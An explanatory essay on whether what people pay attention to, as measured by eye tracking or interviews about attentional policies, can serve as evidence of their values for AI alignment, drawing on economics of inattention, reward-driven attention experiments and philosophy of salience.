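# Measuring human values from what people pay attention to

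## Why look beyond what people say and choose

Value elicitation is any procedure for finding out what people value. Psychologists, economists and pollsters have long done this with interviews, questionnaires and records of purchases. It now matters to people who build AI systems too, because a system that acts for someone needs some account of what that person cares about. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems act in accordance with human values or intentions, mostly learn about people from what they say when asked and what they choose. But people also notice some things and not others, and dwell on some of what they notice. Work in philosophy, economics and computer science bears on whether this kind of attention could serve as evidence of values alongside statements and choices, or even instead of them.

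### Values and preferences

Suppose Elena has an AI assistant that orders her groceries and has to pick a box of eggs every week. Elena thinks animals shouldn't suffer for her convenience, and this also affects what she does about meat and leather. This belief is one of her values. A value is something a person holds to be important for its own sake, that guides many of their choices, and that they would endorse on reflection. Elena also has a preference for free-range eggs over eggs from caged hens. A preference is a ranking of options, whatever the reason for it, so her neighbour may have the same preference because he likes the colour of the yolks.

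In most weeks the assistant could manage with the ranking alone. But when the shop starts to stock an egg substitute made from peas, Elena's ranking of the two old boxes doesn't settle where the new product goes, though her reason for the ranking very nearly does. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes the general argument that preference is a "thin" concept. Formally, a preference is an ordering of two options. It can be read as a disposition to choose, a liking or an all-things-considered judgement, but none of these readings includes the reason for it. People construct their preferences out of reasons and values, so a system that learns only the preferences is unlikely to extend them to new options in ways the person would endorse.

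Alignment researchers still mostly work with preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment from 2016 to 2024, drawn from the most cited work building on four well-known papers. By their count, 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, while 90% treated values as measurable. They also found that 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values and 91% did not specify whose values they meant.

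The 79% figure is less reliable than it looks. Annotators agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value, and their agreement was low after correcting for chance (a kappa of 0.22, where 1 would be perfect). The 82% figure is more reliable, because they agreed in about 86% of cases on whether a paper treated values as preferences or as principles. Smart and colleagues were also already critics of the practice they were counting, and they wrote the scoring rubric. Even if this inflated their figures considerably, the practice would still be common.

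Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a widely used training method, is a clear example of the substitution. Developers show a person two answers from a language model and ask which is better. These rankings are the only information the process takes from people. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict them, and then tune the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

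### What people say

A stated preference is one that a person reports when asked. The assistant could ask Elena how much she cares about the hens. She would probably say "a lot", but she might be wrong. People can't directly observe everything that motivates them, and Elena may never have noticed how often she chooses something for its low price. She may also give the respectable answer because she wants to look good to the assistant's makers or to herself.

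The wording of a question also affects the answer. A person may well answer "Would you pay more to keep hens out of cages?" and "Would you accept a higher grocery bill?" differently, even when both are about the same purchase. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues count such framing effects among the systematic ways people depart from the rational chooser of economic theory. Asking again doesn't solve the problem, since Elena can skew her answer the same way every time.

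Stated preferences also depend on who is asked. Smart and colleagues quote the researchers who trained the language model GPT-3 on human feedback, who admitted that they had aligned it to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their own labellers and researchers.

Still, speech has the advantage that people can explain their reasons. Elena can say why she wants the free-range box, which a receipt wouldn't show.

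### What people choose

Economists have traditionally relied on revealed preferences, which an observer infers from what a person chooses. If Elena takes x when she could have had y, the observer infers that she prefers x. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) acknowledges that this approach has some advantages for AI, since it uses data that a system can get and economists have studied it thoroughly.

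Suppose Elena's receipts show eggs from caged hens three weeks out of four. Perhaps money runs short before payday, and the purchase reflects a constraint. Perhaps she believes that "farm fresh" on the carton means the hens go outdoors. Or perhaps she shops when she is tired, takes the cheap box and resolves to do better next week, which is weakness of will. Gabriel adds addiction and a subtler problem, which he takes from the economist Amartya Sen. People who have had little all their lives may come to want little, so a system that satisfies their preferences also keeps them deprived.

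AI researchers usually allow for mistakes with a model called Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of a choice c proportional to exp(β × E[U(c)]). Here E[U(c)] is the expected utility of the choice, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best option. This works when errors don't consistently favour one option. Elena's errors all favour the cheap box, so an analyst who fits the model to her receipts will conclude that she likes cheap eggs. A looser model doesn't solve the problem either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report from earlier work that even a preference for simple explanations cannot rule out the absurd hypothesis that people act to frustrate their own preferences, because that hypothesis fits the same behaviour.

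Elena may also not have seen the free-range box, and this possibility matters most here. *Revealed Attention* (Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay, 2012) describes a person using a search engine who looks only at the first page of results and picks the best item there. The item she would have liked most is on a page she never opens. An observer who knows that both items were available wrongly concludes that she prefers the one she picked, even though she has a definite preference and acts on it as well as she can. A company with an unpopular product faces the same ambiguity, because customers may dislike the product or may never have noticed it, and each problem needs a different remedy.

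Masatlioglu and colleagues show that choices can sometimes resolve the ambiguity. They call the options a person considers the consideration set, and they assume that this set stays the same if an option she was ignoring disappears. So if removing an unchosen option changes her choice, she must have been considering that option, and she preferred her original choice to it.

Suppose Elena only ever looks at the two cheapest boxes of eggs. The shop has caged, barn and free-range eggs, in rising order of price, and she buys barn. The shop then drops the caged eggs, and she buys free-range. An observer who doesn't know her habit can infer that she had considered the caged eggs and liked them less than barn. But the observer can't tell from these two purchases whether she prefers free-range to barn, because she may have overlooked the barn eggs the second time. And an observer can infer nothing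 this way about a shopper who buys the same box every week, whatever else is on the shelf.

Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, puts the difficulty generally: standard choice data run together what people want and what they perceive. Conlon (2025), in *Inattention, Information Provision, and (Failures of) Revealed Preference*, gives it an exact form. Take two attributes of a product, k and j, and compare how strongly demand reacts when each improves by one unit. Under simple assumptions,

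ΔD_k / ΔD_j = (v_k / v_j) × (Δâ_k / Δâ_j) × (θ_k / θ_j)

Here ΔD is the change in demand, v is how much the person cares about the attribute, Δâ is how much of the change in the attribute she is aware of, and θ, between 0 and 1, is how much she attends to the attribute when she chooses. Let k be the hens' housing and j the price, and suppose that Elena reacts half as strongly to housing as to price. She may care half as much about housing. She may also care about both equally but know of only half the change in housing, or know of the full change but give housing half as much attention. The ratio is the same in all three cases, so nobody can tell which is true without more data.

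Conlon then ran an experiment in which he knew the first two terms. About 590 people online each made 80 choices between two options, one of which consisted of coins and coloured boxes with fixed cash values. Everything converted to money, so a cent should have counted the same wherever it came from. But participants responded most to one attribute, and their choices reacted between 25% and 89% less to equally valuable changes in the others. Afterwards, the great majority could correctly state what every item was worth, and those who knew all the values showed much the same distortion. So asking people what they knew would not have exposed it, and an analyst who relied only on their choices would have badly misjudged what they cared about.

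A modest use of attention is to correct choice data, because an analyst who could estimate θ separately would have one fewer unknown. A bolder idea is that attention is itself evidence of values, because people notice what matters to them.

### Attention and the eye tracker

To attend is to give some things priority over others in perception, thought or action. Wu's *Attention as Selection for Action Defended* builds on the nineteenth-century psychologist William James, who wrote that attention implies "withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others". Looking is only one way to attend. Wu's examples include following one voice at a loud party, recalling an event and weighing reasons for a decision.

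Some attention is deliberate, as when Elena searches the carton for the line about housing. Other attention is captured, as when a red discount sticker draws her eye before she has decided anything. According to *Frequency-dependent modulation of foveal contrast sensitivity by fine-scale exogenously triggered attention*, a deliberate shift takes some 200 to 300 milliseconds and a person can sustain it, while capture is faster, automatic and brief. Deliberate attention is the more natural evidence of values, but captured attention also depends on a person's past experience. Things that have repeatedly come with rewards can capture attention whatever a person is trying to do, and *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli* mentions the wrappers of high-calorie foods and the lights of gambling machines. Such a glance reflects past pleasure, which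 the person may or may not endorse.

Attention can also move while the eyes stay still. *Uncovering Distinct Drivers of Covert Attention in Complex Environments With Pupillometry* gives the example of a driver who watches the road ahead while a motorcycle approaching from the side draws her attention. Psychologists call this covert attention, as opposed to overt attention, which moves with the gaze.

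An eye tracker records overt attention by estimating where a person looks. It usually shines near-infrared light on the eyes and films them. Software then finds the centre of the pupil and the light's reflection on the cornea, the clear front of the eye, and works out the direction of gaze from their relative positions. To calibrate the tracker, the person first looks at targets in known places so that the software can adapt to their eyes, as *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 3* (Nyström, Hooge and colleagues, 2025) explains. Modern trackers are typically accurate to between half a degree and one degree of visual angle, according to *From zero to lab*. On a screen 60 centimetres away, that is an error of about a centimetre at most, so a tracker can show which egg box a person is looking at but not which word of small print.

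Gaze is informative because people see fine detail only with the fovea, a small region at the centre of the retina. To see the world sharply, they have to keep moving their eyes, typically several times a second (Hessels, Nuthmann and colleagues, 2024, *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 1*). Between these movements, the eyes rest on one place for a short period, called a fixation. Dwell time is the total time spent looking at an item, and may include several fixations. To measure it, researchers draw an outline around each item, such as the welfare label on Elena's carton, and add up the time her gaze spends inside it.

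None of this measures attention directly. Hooge, Nuthmann and colleagues (2025) stress in *The fundamentals of eye tracking part 2* that researchers infer attention from a proxy such as prolonged gaze, and that they still debate whether people attend to the place they fixate on. Even a clear result can be interpreted in more than one way. *Impact of AI-generated characters on visual attention and prefrontal cognitive responses* treats longer looking as a sign of either sustained interest or a heavier mental load. Elena may have looked at the welfare label for four seconds because she cares about hens, or because the label is badly written.

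To learn more about people's values, some researchers interview them about their attentional policies, the criteria they regularly attend to when they make a certain kind of choice. Others use the attentional drift-diffusion model, in which an option counts for less while the person is looking elsewhere.

### What a measure of values must pass

Any method has to be reliable, meaning that it gives the same result for the same person when repeated. If Elena's gaze suggests on Monday that she cares most about animals and on Thursday that she cares most about low prices, with nothing changed in between, the assistant has learned nothing lasting about her. With eye tracking, part of the variation can come from the software. Hooge and colleagues point out that changing the settings of the program that picks out fixations can alter both their number and their length. Yet *Eye Tracking and AI-Generated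 Content*, a 2026 review, reports that only nine of 23 studies clearly identified the procedure they had used to pick out fixations.

A reliable measure may still be wrong, as a bathroom scale may read two kilos heavy every morning. Validity is the extent to which a measure captures what it is meant to capture, and a researcher has to test it against something other than the measure itself. Showing that Elena's long looks at the welfare label predict more long looks next week does little to establish validity. Her looks should also agree with what she says after some thought, or with what she buys when price doesn't matter and she can easily see all the boxes. Those measures are flawed too, but in different ways. A tight budget doesn't limit what Elena says, and vanity affects a private purchase less. Agreement between measures is the strongest evidence when they would not go wrong for the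 same reasons.

A measure based on attention can also be gamed. Once egg producers know that the assistant relies on gaze, they will print brighter cartons, and Elena could game it herself by staring at the welfare label. Conlon found that attention is easy to redirect. A line on the screen reminding participants what one item was worth made their choices 69% more responsive to that item, though most of them already knew the value and he had told them that the reminders were random. In another part of the experiment, participants overestimated their chances in a lottery attached to one option, guessing 27% on average when the true figure was about 10%. Telling them the true odds made them 5.1 percentage points more likely to choose that option, apparently because the bad news drew their attention to a prize they had been neglecting. Gaming is more dangerous when the system is powerful because,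 as Gabriel warns, the best outcome by a proxy that is almost right can be disastrous by the true objective.

Finally, the procedure has to be acceptable to the people it measures. Gabriel argues that AI systems should follow principles that people with differing moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, and it seems reasonable to hold the way a system learns their values to the same standard. Elena may be happy to hand over her receipts but refuse a camera that tracks her eyes. If she refuses, the assistant has no gaze data from her, and a sample of people who agreed may not represent her values.

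## Does what a person notices show what the person values?

In *The Ethics of Attention*, Watzl imagines an observer who knows everything about a person's attention and nothing else about her mind. The observer knows what she focuses on and how much, what tends to grab her attention and what never does, and how well she can control it, but not what she believes, wants or feels. Watzl claims that the observer would learn a good deal about her character and values from her attention alone.

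This is plausible. If Elena spots every limping dog in the street, keeps thinking about a farm she once drove past and reads the welfare label on every carton, the observer can guess that she cares about animals. But the observer has a much better record than an eye tracker could supply. It includes what she thinks about as well as what she looks at, and it separates what drew her attention from what she made herself attend to. It also describes things as she sees them, so it includes "she attended to the hens' living conditions" rather than "her gaze rested on the lower left corner of the carton", which is uninformative about her values. So even if Watzl is right about his observer, a researcher with a gaze recording might learn little. How much the researcher can learn depends on why noticing would be connected to valuing.

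### Attention as an order of priority

A person has many mental states at once. In the shop, Elena sees two boxes of eggs, hears music, feels the cold from the fridges and half thinks about dinner. According to Watzl, attending means ordering these states so that some are central and others peripheral. If Elena is absorbed in comparing the boxes, seeing them has priority over hearing the music. This account covers looking, listening and worrying alike, though psychologists often treat "attention" as a label for several loosely related processes.

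Two forces shape the order. One is deliberate attention, which Elena guides herself. The other is salience, which is how strongly something draws a person's attention without her deliberately seeking it. Watzl calls salience a "passive force" because Elena can't choose what strikes her any more than she can choose what she sees when she opens her eyes.

The order of Elena's mental states also orders things in the world by how much she attends to each. Watzl doubts that it gives more than an order. It probably makes no sense to say that one thing gets twice as much attention as another, although one can say "much more" if many other things lie, or could lie, between the two in the order. An eye tracker measures looking time in seconds, but if Elena looks at the welfare label for four seconds and the price for two, it doesn't follow that she gives the label twice as much attention, let alone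 that she values welfare twice as much.

### The blind date

Elena's neighbour goes on a blind date. His date is gorgeous, and he can think of little else all evening. He doesn't notice that she never asks him a question and is horribly rude to the waiter. A friend who hears about the evening calls him shallow.

The example comes from Archer's *Salience and what matters*. She asks what salience must be for the friend's criticism to be fair, given that people don't decide what they notice. The possible answers connect noticing to valuing in different ways.

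On the simplest account, salience is only a pull on attention. The date's looks drew the neighbour's attention and her manners didn't. Archer calls this the minimal account and finds a version of it in Watzl's work. It doesn't assume any connection between salience and values, so researchers who wanted to use salience as evidence would have to test how often people notice what they value. It also makes the friend's criticism puzzling, since people don't blame each other for involuntary responses such as a heartbeat. One could reply that the neighbour has trained his attention badly over the years, like someone who watches so many violent films that punching is the first thing that occurs to him in a quarrel. Archer accepts that people sometimes criticise each other for this, but she thinks the friend is complaining about what the neighbour noticed that evening, not how he came to be that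 way.

In a 2005 article, the philosopher Angela Smith connects what people notice with their standing evaluations, their lasting views about what matters. As Archer reads her, these views both cause and rationalise what a person finds salient, where rationalising something means supplying a reason for it, possibly a bad one. Smith contrasts this with nausea before a public talk. The speaker's belief that the talk is important and could go wrong causes the nausea, but the nausea isn't a response to reasons. The neighbour's noticing is a response to reasons, because his date's looks stand out to him in light of his view that looks matter a great deal.

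If Smith is right, what a person notices is a fallible sign of what the person values. Her view also suggests a test. If the neighbour really changes his mind about looks, he should start to notice other things. Attention that stays the same after a person's change of mind doesn't reflect the person's judgement.

Archer objects that this makes the evening only evidence that the neighbour is shallow, but the friend's complaint is that he was *being* shallow. So she holds that in cases like this one, finding something salient is itself an evaluation. The looks being salient means that they hold his attention because, at that moment, he takes them to matter. What she calls the naive version of this view requires nothing more. She rejects it because a single evening may be out of character and so show little about him. In her own, sophisticated version, the momentary evaluation grows out of a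 long-standing outlook on what matters. That outlook is partly unformed and becomes definite only when the person meets a particular situation.

If noticing is part of valuing, then studying what people notice seems to help researchers measure values, though less than they might hope. An outlook in Archer's sense isn't a ranked list that a researcher could read off. She quotes the philosopher David Wiggins, who holds that a person's concerns compete and need not have a fixed order. Elena's attention in the egg aisle would then show what matters to her there, and a researcher would have to watch her in many other situations before saying anything more general.

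The more serious problem comes from an example of Watzl's. A fire alarm captures your attention even though you know it is only a test, and it is so annoying because you don't think it matters. Archer leaves open whether "salience" has two senses or whether the alarm isn't properly salient at all. Either way, some of the things that hold a person's attention involve an evaluation and others don't, and a recording of her gaze may look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would already need to know what she thinks matters. So even if Archer is right about what salience is, researchers would still need to check a measure of attention against something else.

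### Moral vision and concern

Iris Murdoch, the novelist and philosopher, made attention central to ethics in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). She thought much of moral life consists of learning to see other people accurately, with what she called a "just and loving gaze directed on an individual reality". Watzl quotes the phrase in a shorter version of *The Ethics of Attention* and points out that staring at people wouldn't count as this kind of gaze.

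He also discusses a case from the philosopher Lawrence Blum. John and Joan are on the subway, near a woman carrying a heavy shopping bag. Both are aware of her, but only Joan is struck by the woman's discomfort. Blum thinks that if John is generally like this, he has a defect of character, whatever he then does, because he misses part of the moral reality in front of him. Yet John may have looked at the woman for as long as Joan did.

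Murdoch also sees attention as a continual effort, made in small steps, to resist illusion. This suggests that what people notice can lag behind what they value. If John is ashamed of how little he notices and is trying to do better, he already values being considerate, but a record of what strikes him would underestimate how much.

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon says that a person has a desire in the "directed-attention" sense when her attention turns insistently to considerations that seem to her to count in favour of something. Elena has such a desire for the free-range eggs if thoughts of hens outdoors keep occurring to her as reasons to buy them. This idea is narrower than salience and excludes the fire alarm, because the noise doesn't seem to be a reason for anything. But a desire of this kind still isn't a value, because something can keep seeming like a reason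 after a person has decided that it isn't one. Scanlon describes being drawn again and again to advertisements for new computers while believing that a new one would do him no real good.

Chappell and Yetter-Chappell (2016) write in *Virtue and Salience*, "What we find salient reveals what we care about." But their own cases show that an observer needs to know more than what a person notices to draw that inference. In one, taken from Blum, a white man called Tim is waiting for a taxi near a black woman and her daughter. A cab drives past them and stops for him, and he gets in with relief. If the driver's discrimination doesn't strike Tim, he seems to lack concern. But Chappell and Yetter-Chappell think it would reflect much worse on him if he noticed and didn't care. A measure that counted attention as concern would score Tim higher for noticing, even though he may care less in that case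 than if he hadn't noticed.

Another case comes from Peter Singer's argument about famine relief, in which he compares a person who lets a child drown in a nearby pond with a person who doesn't give money to save a distant child. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell allow that both may be equally wrong but deny that both show equally bad character. People don't constantly feel the force of everything they care about, and something has to activate their concern. A child drowning in front of them activates whatever concern they have, so someone who walks on must have almost none. A distant child is much easier to ignore, even for a fairly kind person. As further evidence, they cite Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants were less willing to give a victim what they believed were electric shocks when the victim was closer.

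What a person notices may depend on how near and vivid a thing is, as well as on how much she cares about it. Elena may think more about a neighbour's sick cat than about a million caged hens. An assistant that concluded she cares more about the cat might be mistaking the hens' distance from her for a lack of concern about them.

Chappell and Yetter-Chappell also distinguish being drawn to something from making oneself attend to it. They discuss someone who sets alarms through the day to remind herself to think about what others have done for her, and they suspect that this may not be enough to make her a grateful person. They may be right, but she still seems to value gratitude, at least if a value is something a person would endorse on reflection. She has thought about gratitude and decided that it matters, while someone to whom grateful thoughts come easily may never have considered the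 question. Neither kind of attention is better evidence of values in every case, and a researcher has to know which kind a recording contains.

### Noticing without valuing

Much of what people notice has little to do with their values. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell describe a black-and-white picture of a fruit bowl in which almost everyone will notice the one bright yellow banana. Woodman (2026) explains in *Visual attention* that the earliest stages of the visual system already extract such differences from the surroundings. Many of the looks that an eye tracker records are also too quick and automatic to mean much on their own. Wu estimates in *Movements of Mind. Post 2* that people make one to three eye movements a second, or up to 10,000 an hour, and that most attention in waking life is automatic.

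A researcher can partly correct for the effect of bright colours by comparing people who look at the same shelf. If everyone looks at the red discount sticker and only Elena also looks at the welfare label, the researcher can attribute the shared attention to the sticker and treat Elena's attention to the label as possible evidence about her. This doesn't help when something unrelated to values draws only one person's attention.

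Attention to pain clearly shows little about what a person values. Elena's headache can occupy her all afternoon, but that shows at most that she would like it to stop. Fear is less clear-cut. A father who can't take his eyes off his small son at the edge of a busy road is afraid because he loves him, so his attention expresses a value very directly. A man afraid of a harmless spider might stare just as intensely without expressing a value of that sort.

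Archer discusses people with obsessive compulsive disorder who have what psychiatrists call good insight. For example, a mother is listening to her child talk about school, but she keeps thinking about the fact that she hasn't washed her hands for half an hour. She understands that this doesn't matter and that the child's story does. Archer considers whether she might be making two conflicting evaluations at once, swinging between them, or finding that the thought of her hands stands out without any evaluation. The choice between these descriptions makes little difference to someone building an assistant, because an assistant that took clean hands to be what she values most, and kept reminding her about them, would make her life worse in any case.

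Addiction raises the same problem. Things connected with a drug draw the attention of people addicted to it, including those who badly want to stop. Someone who spends an hour watching videos and later regrets it is in a similar but milder position.

Even genuine, sustained attention can also mislead an observer, because it shows which subject matters to a person but not the person's attitude toward it. The philosopher Nicolas Bommarito, whom Watzl quotes, imagines a teenager who has been reading Nietzsche. He pays close attention to his parents' support and takes it as proof of how disgustingly weak they are. His attention does express a value, perhaps a belief in strength or independence, but an observer who knew only that he often thinks about his parents' help would probably take him for a grateful son.

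### Valuing without noticing

People can also pay very little attention to what they value. Archer points out that a person's partner may matter to her more than anything else and still not be what she notices most. Her partner is a settled part of her life, so her attention often goes to the day's work or to an acquaintance who happens to be speaking.

Elena decided years ago not to buy leather, and now she walks past leather shoes without looking at them. Her friend is still wondering whether leather is acceptable, so she stops and reads the labels. A simple measure of attention would wrongly suggest that the friend cares more about animals, when her view is only less settled.

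So a lack of attention is poor evidence that a person doesn't value something. It becomes better evidence when the person could easily see that the value is under threat. If someone told Elena that her new canvas shoes had leather soles, she would probably start reading labels again. If she still paid no attention, that would be a good reason to doubt how much she cares.

### Colours that used to pay

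Anderson, Laurent and Yantis (2011) showed in *Value-driven attentional capture* that rewards of a few cents can make ordinary people pay unwanted attention to something as arbitrary as a colour. A researcher therefore couldn't remove all unwanted attention by screening out people with phobias and addictions.

Their first experiment had 26 participants. In a training phase of 1,008 trials, participants searched a display of coloured circles for a red or green one and reported whether a bar inside it was vertical or horizontal. For half of the participants, a correct answer earned 5 cents on 80% of trials with a red circle and 1 cent on the rest, while the odds were reversed for green. For the other half, green was the better-paid colour. The correct answer did not depend on colour, and nobody told the participants how the payments worked.

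After the payments stopped, participants did 480 more trials in which they looked for the one odd shape in a display. The odd shape was never red or green, and the researchers told participants to ignore colour. In half of these trials, one of the other shapes was red or green. Participants took 665 milliseconds on average when neither colour was present, 673 when the low-paying colour was there and 681 when the high-paying colour was. The high-paying colour slowed them even though it was no brighter than the others and no longer useful.

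Anderson and colleagues repeated the experiment with 24 new participants, only 240 training trials and payments twice as large, and got nearly the same result. Nineteen of them returned 4 to 21 days later and, with no further training, were still slower when one of the old colours appeared (630 milliseconds with the high-paying colour, against 614 with neither). In this shorter version, participants also took 66 milliseconds longer to respond when the target appeared where a high-paying colour had just been than when it appeared elsewhere. The researchers took this as a sign that attention had gone to that spot and then left it.

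Another possible explanation is that participants' attention went to red and green out of habit rather than because of the money, since they had spent the training phase looking for those colours. *Reward can modulate attentional capture, independent of top-down set* credits this objection to Le Pelley and colleagues. Anderson and colleagues had tried to rule out a similar explanation by training ten more people for a flat fee. These people showed no slowing, which supports the role of reward, but ten people is a small sample for detecting an effect of 16 milliseconds.

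Le Pelley and colleagues designed a better test, in which a coloured shape shows how much the participant can win but is never the thing to find. *Effects of outcome revaluation on attentional prioritisation of reward-related stimuli* reports eye-tracking experiments in which looking at the coloured shape also cancelled the prize. Participants still looked at it, though they were trying not to, and did so more often when its colour signalled a large prize.

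The same experiments come close to the test that Smith's view suggests, because the researchers changed what the prizes were worth. Each colour stood for a fruit, one worth 500 points and the other 10. After training, the researchers told 51 students that both fruits were now worth 10. All of them could state the new values correctly, yet they kept looking more often at the colour that stood for the formerly valuable fruit. The result was similar for 55 other students, who learned that both fruits were now worth 500. In a further experiment, the two fruits swapped values. The pattern reversed only after participants had won fruits under the new values, even though they already knew about the swap.

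When rewards change, attention may not follow completely. Liao and Anderson (2020), in *Inertia in value-driven attention*, changed which colour paid well in the middle of training. Attention shifted towards the new colour, but some bias towards the old one remained, and in a later test attention at first favoured the old colour again. However, *Learned Value Magnifies Salience-Based Attentional Capture* (2011), by the same three researchers as the original experiment, found that when the formerly rewarded item was also visually conspicuous, the extra distraction faded over several hundred trials.

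Recent work also suggests that people form these habits only for features they attend to while those features signal a reward. In *The role of selective attention in value-modulated attentional capture*, Garre-Frutos, Vadillo and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people a similar search task in which one distractor colour meant ten times as many points as another. Now and then they asked half of the participants what colour the distractor had been, and the other half which side it had been on. Among those asked about colour, the high-value colour slowed people by about 10 milliseconds more than the low-value colour did. Among those asked about position, the difference was about 1 millisecond, which is indistinguishable from zero. Garre-Frutos and colleagues also cite work in which such a habit, once learned, lasted more than a year.

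These effects are small. Sixteen milliseconds would hardly matter if Elena spent four seconds reading a label, and experiments with coloured circles don't show that past rewards explain most of what people look at. But sweets, cigarettes and gambling machines have given people much larger rewards than 5 cents, over years, so the effects outside the laboratory could be much larger. The effects also differ between people. In both of the rewarded experiments by Anderson and colleagues, participants with a smaller visual working memory, the ability to hold in mind what they have just seen, were more distracted (a correlation of about −0.47). A measure of values that relied on gaze could therefore be less accurate for some people than for others, for reasons unrelated to their values.

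### Choosing which attention to count

One proposal for keeping attention as evidence of values is to count only stable patterns. This fits Archer's view that a one-off evaluation reveals little about a person, and it excludes reactions to sudden noises and what someone noticed on an unusual evening. Researchers could also leave out the fastest eye movements, which the high-reward colours influenced most. But phobias, addictions and the colour habits are stable too, so using only stable patterns improves reliability much more than validity.

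Another proposal is to count only attention that the person endorses. The mother with obsessive compulsive disorder would disown her attention to her hands, and the person who wants to stop smoking his attention to cigarettes. This deals with the hardest counterexamples, because endorsement on reflection is part of what makes something a value. An easier substitute would be to count only deliberate attention. Kant would have had some sympathy with this, since he said, in a passage Watzl quotes, that attention is useful only when it is under our free choice. But it would exclude Joan's attention in Blum's example, because she is struck by the woman's discomfort without trying to be.

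Asking for endorsement makes the researcher depend again on what people say, which vanity and blind spots can distort. Attention would no longer be independent evidence, but it could still help the researcher find questions to ask. Elena might never mention transport conditions if someone asked her what she values, but if she keeps stopping at news stories about them, the assistant could ask her why. Some researchers directly ask people which things they attend to for their own sake, and not merely as a means to something else.

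The teenager's case suggests a third restriction, which is to count attention only together with the feeling that accompanies it. Watzl sees two ways to describe the case. Gratitude may require the right emotions as well as the right attention, or the teenager may be attending in the wrong way, because contempt has priority in his mind. Watzl thinks the choice depends on whether a spiteful person who attends to his parents' help is at least partly grateful. The choice matters little for measurement, because under either description the researcher has to find out how the person feels about what he is looking at. Feeling would also distinguish the father at the roadside from an idle onlooker, but not from the man with the spider. Both men are afraid, and they differ in whether their fear would survive reflection.

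Feeling helps to show whether a person is for or against what has her attention, and endorsement helps to show whether she stands by it, but a plain gaze recording does not include either.

### Noticing what one ought to notice

Much of this philosophy is about how people should attend, which is a separate question from what their attention shows about their values. Watzl mainly argues for an "ethics of attention" comparable to the long debate about what people ought to believe. Whiteley (2023), in *A Woman First and a Philosopher Second*, discusses people who complain that others see them mainly as a woman, as black or as disabled, and only then as a philosopher, an artist or a student. Whiteley argues that giving too much attention to the wrong property of someone, relative to their other properties, can be a subtle way of disrespecting them. This claim is about what colleagues owe each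 other, and it leaves open what any particular colleague values. A man may focus on a colleague's gender because he thinks less of women, or because she stands out as the only woman in the room.

A person can also pay attention exactly as he should without caring. A lifeguard who watches the swimmers all day because he would otherwise lose his job is paying attention well, but he may not care much about the swimmers. We can also use attention as evidence of what a person values without settling which patterns of attention are virtuous. Chappell and Yetter-Chappell argue that modest people don't find their own achievements especially salient, but one of the two says in a footnote that she isn't convinced modesty is a virtue. They could still agree about what a person's attention to her own achievements shows.

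The difference between what people notice and what they value matters most when they attend badly by their own standards. Watzl describes an employer with an unconscious prejudice who dwells on the weak parts of some applicants' CVs and the strong parts of others'. She wants to hire the best person, but her skewed attention makes that harder. An AI system that learned her values from her gaze would learn the prejudice as well. If she would reject the prejudice, the system can correct for it by her own standards and still be learning what she values. If she wouldn't, its designers may have good moral reasons to overrule her, but they would then be applying their own values instead of measuring hers.

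## Asking people what they attend to

An eye tracker can record that Elena looked at the welfare label, but not why. An interviewer could ask her what she looks out for when she buys eggs, and whether it matters to her for its own sake. In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) bases his definition of values on questions like these. He argues that a person's values are certain ways of directing attention, and that a good interview can bring them out.

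Edelman wants an alternative to revealed preferences, but he sees why economists and the designers of recommender systems keep using them. Revealed preferences are detailed and cover every area of life. They show what people do when they have to give something up, and they exist even for people who are bad at explaining themselves. He thinks any replacement has to nearly match them in all of these respects.

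### Choosing what to look for

Suppose a man makes a witty remark to his colleagues. He chooses it over saying nothing and over his second-best joke. But the remark only occurred to him because he had earlier decided to put his attention into finding witty things to say. He had been trying out phrases in his head and looking for the funny side of situations. Edelman thinks this earlier choice reveals more about the man than his choice of remark.

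Revealed preference takes the options as given, so it misses the earlier choice of which options to consider. Masatlioglu and colleagues also noticed that people consider only some of their options, but they treated this as an obstacle to finding out what a person prefers. Edelman is more interested in how the person came to consider those options.

He calls a standing criterion of this kind an attentional policy. Elena attends to the hens' living conditions when she buys eggs, and her neighbour attends to the colour of the yolk. These policies can be much more specific than the words people normally use for values. Two people who try to be honest would both tell a pollster that they value honesty, even if one attends to what he feels about each topic and shows it, while the other attends to false impressions a listener might get and tries to prevent them.

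People also have to choose among policies, because nobody can attend to everything at once. Edelman would like his words to be kind, honest, tactful, humble and inspiring all at once, but when he looks for something witty to say, he can't attend to many of these qualities. Choosing a policy, like making a purchase, therefore means giving something up, which is why he thinks policies reflect real priorities.

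The argument is weaker if the man never decided to look for jokes. He may have grown up in a family where everyone joked, and picked up the habit the way Anderson and colleagues' participants learned to notice red circles. His attention would then reflect his upbringing more than any choice he made. Edelman allows for this only in passing, when he says that such traits "may not just be" inborn.

An interviewer can at least check that a policy exists. Edelman suggests asking about recent situations and the options the person found by following the policy, including ones she didn't take. If Elena attends to the hens' living conditions, she should remember a carton she picked up and put back. She should also know when the policy doesn't apply, for example that she doesn't ask about the eggs when a friend makes her breakfast. Someone who has only heard that caring about hens is admirable would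 probably struggle with both questions.

### Attending for its own sake

Many attentional policies have nothing to do with values. Edelman watches the road when he drives because he doesn't want to crash, and he imagines a job where he is careful with his words because his boss fires anyone who speaks imprecisely. He contrasts these with a decision to be more honest with friends. After he opens up to a friend about a struggle, the friendship feels closer, he finds it easier to know what to say, and the friend is unexpectedly helpful. He treats these benefits as evidence that honesty is part of what a good friendship is, rather than as the point of being honest.

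Edelman calls an attentional policy constitutive if a person follows it for its own sake, and instrumental if they follow it only as a means to something else. He thinks people have a practical reason to form constitutive policies, since someone who has concluded that honesty belongs in friendship doesn't have to weigh the costs and benefits of being honest in every conversation.

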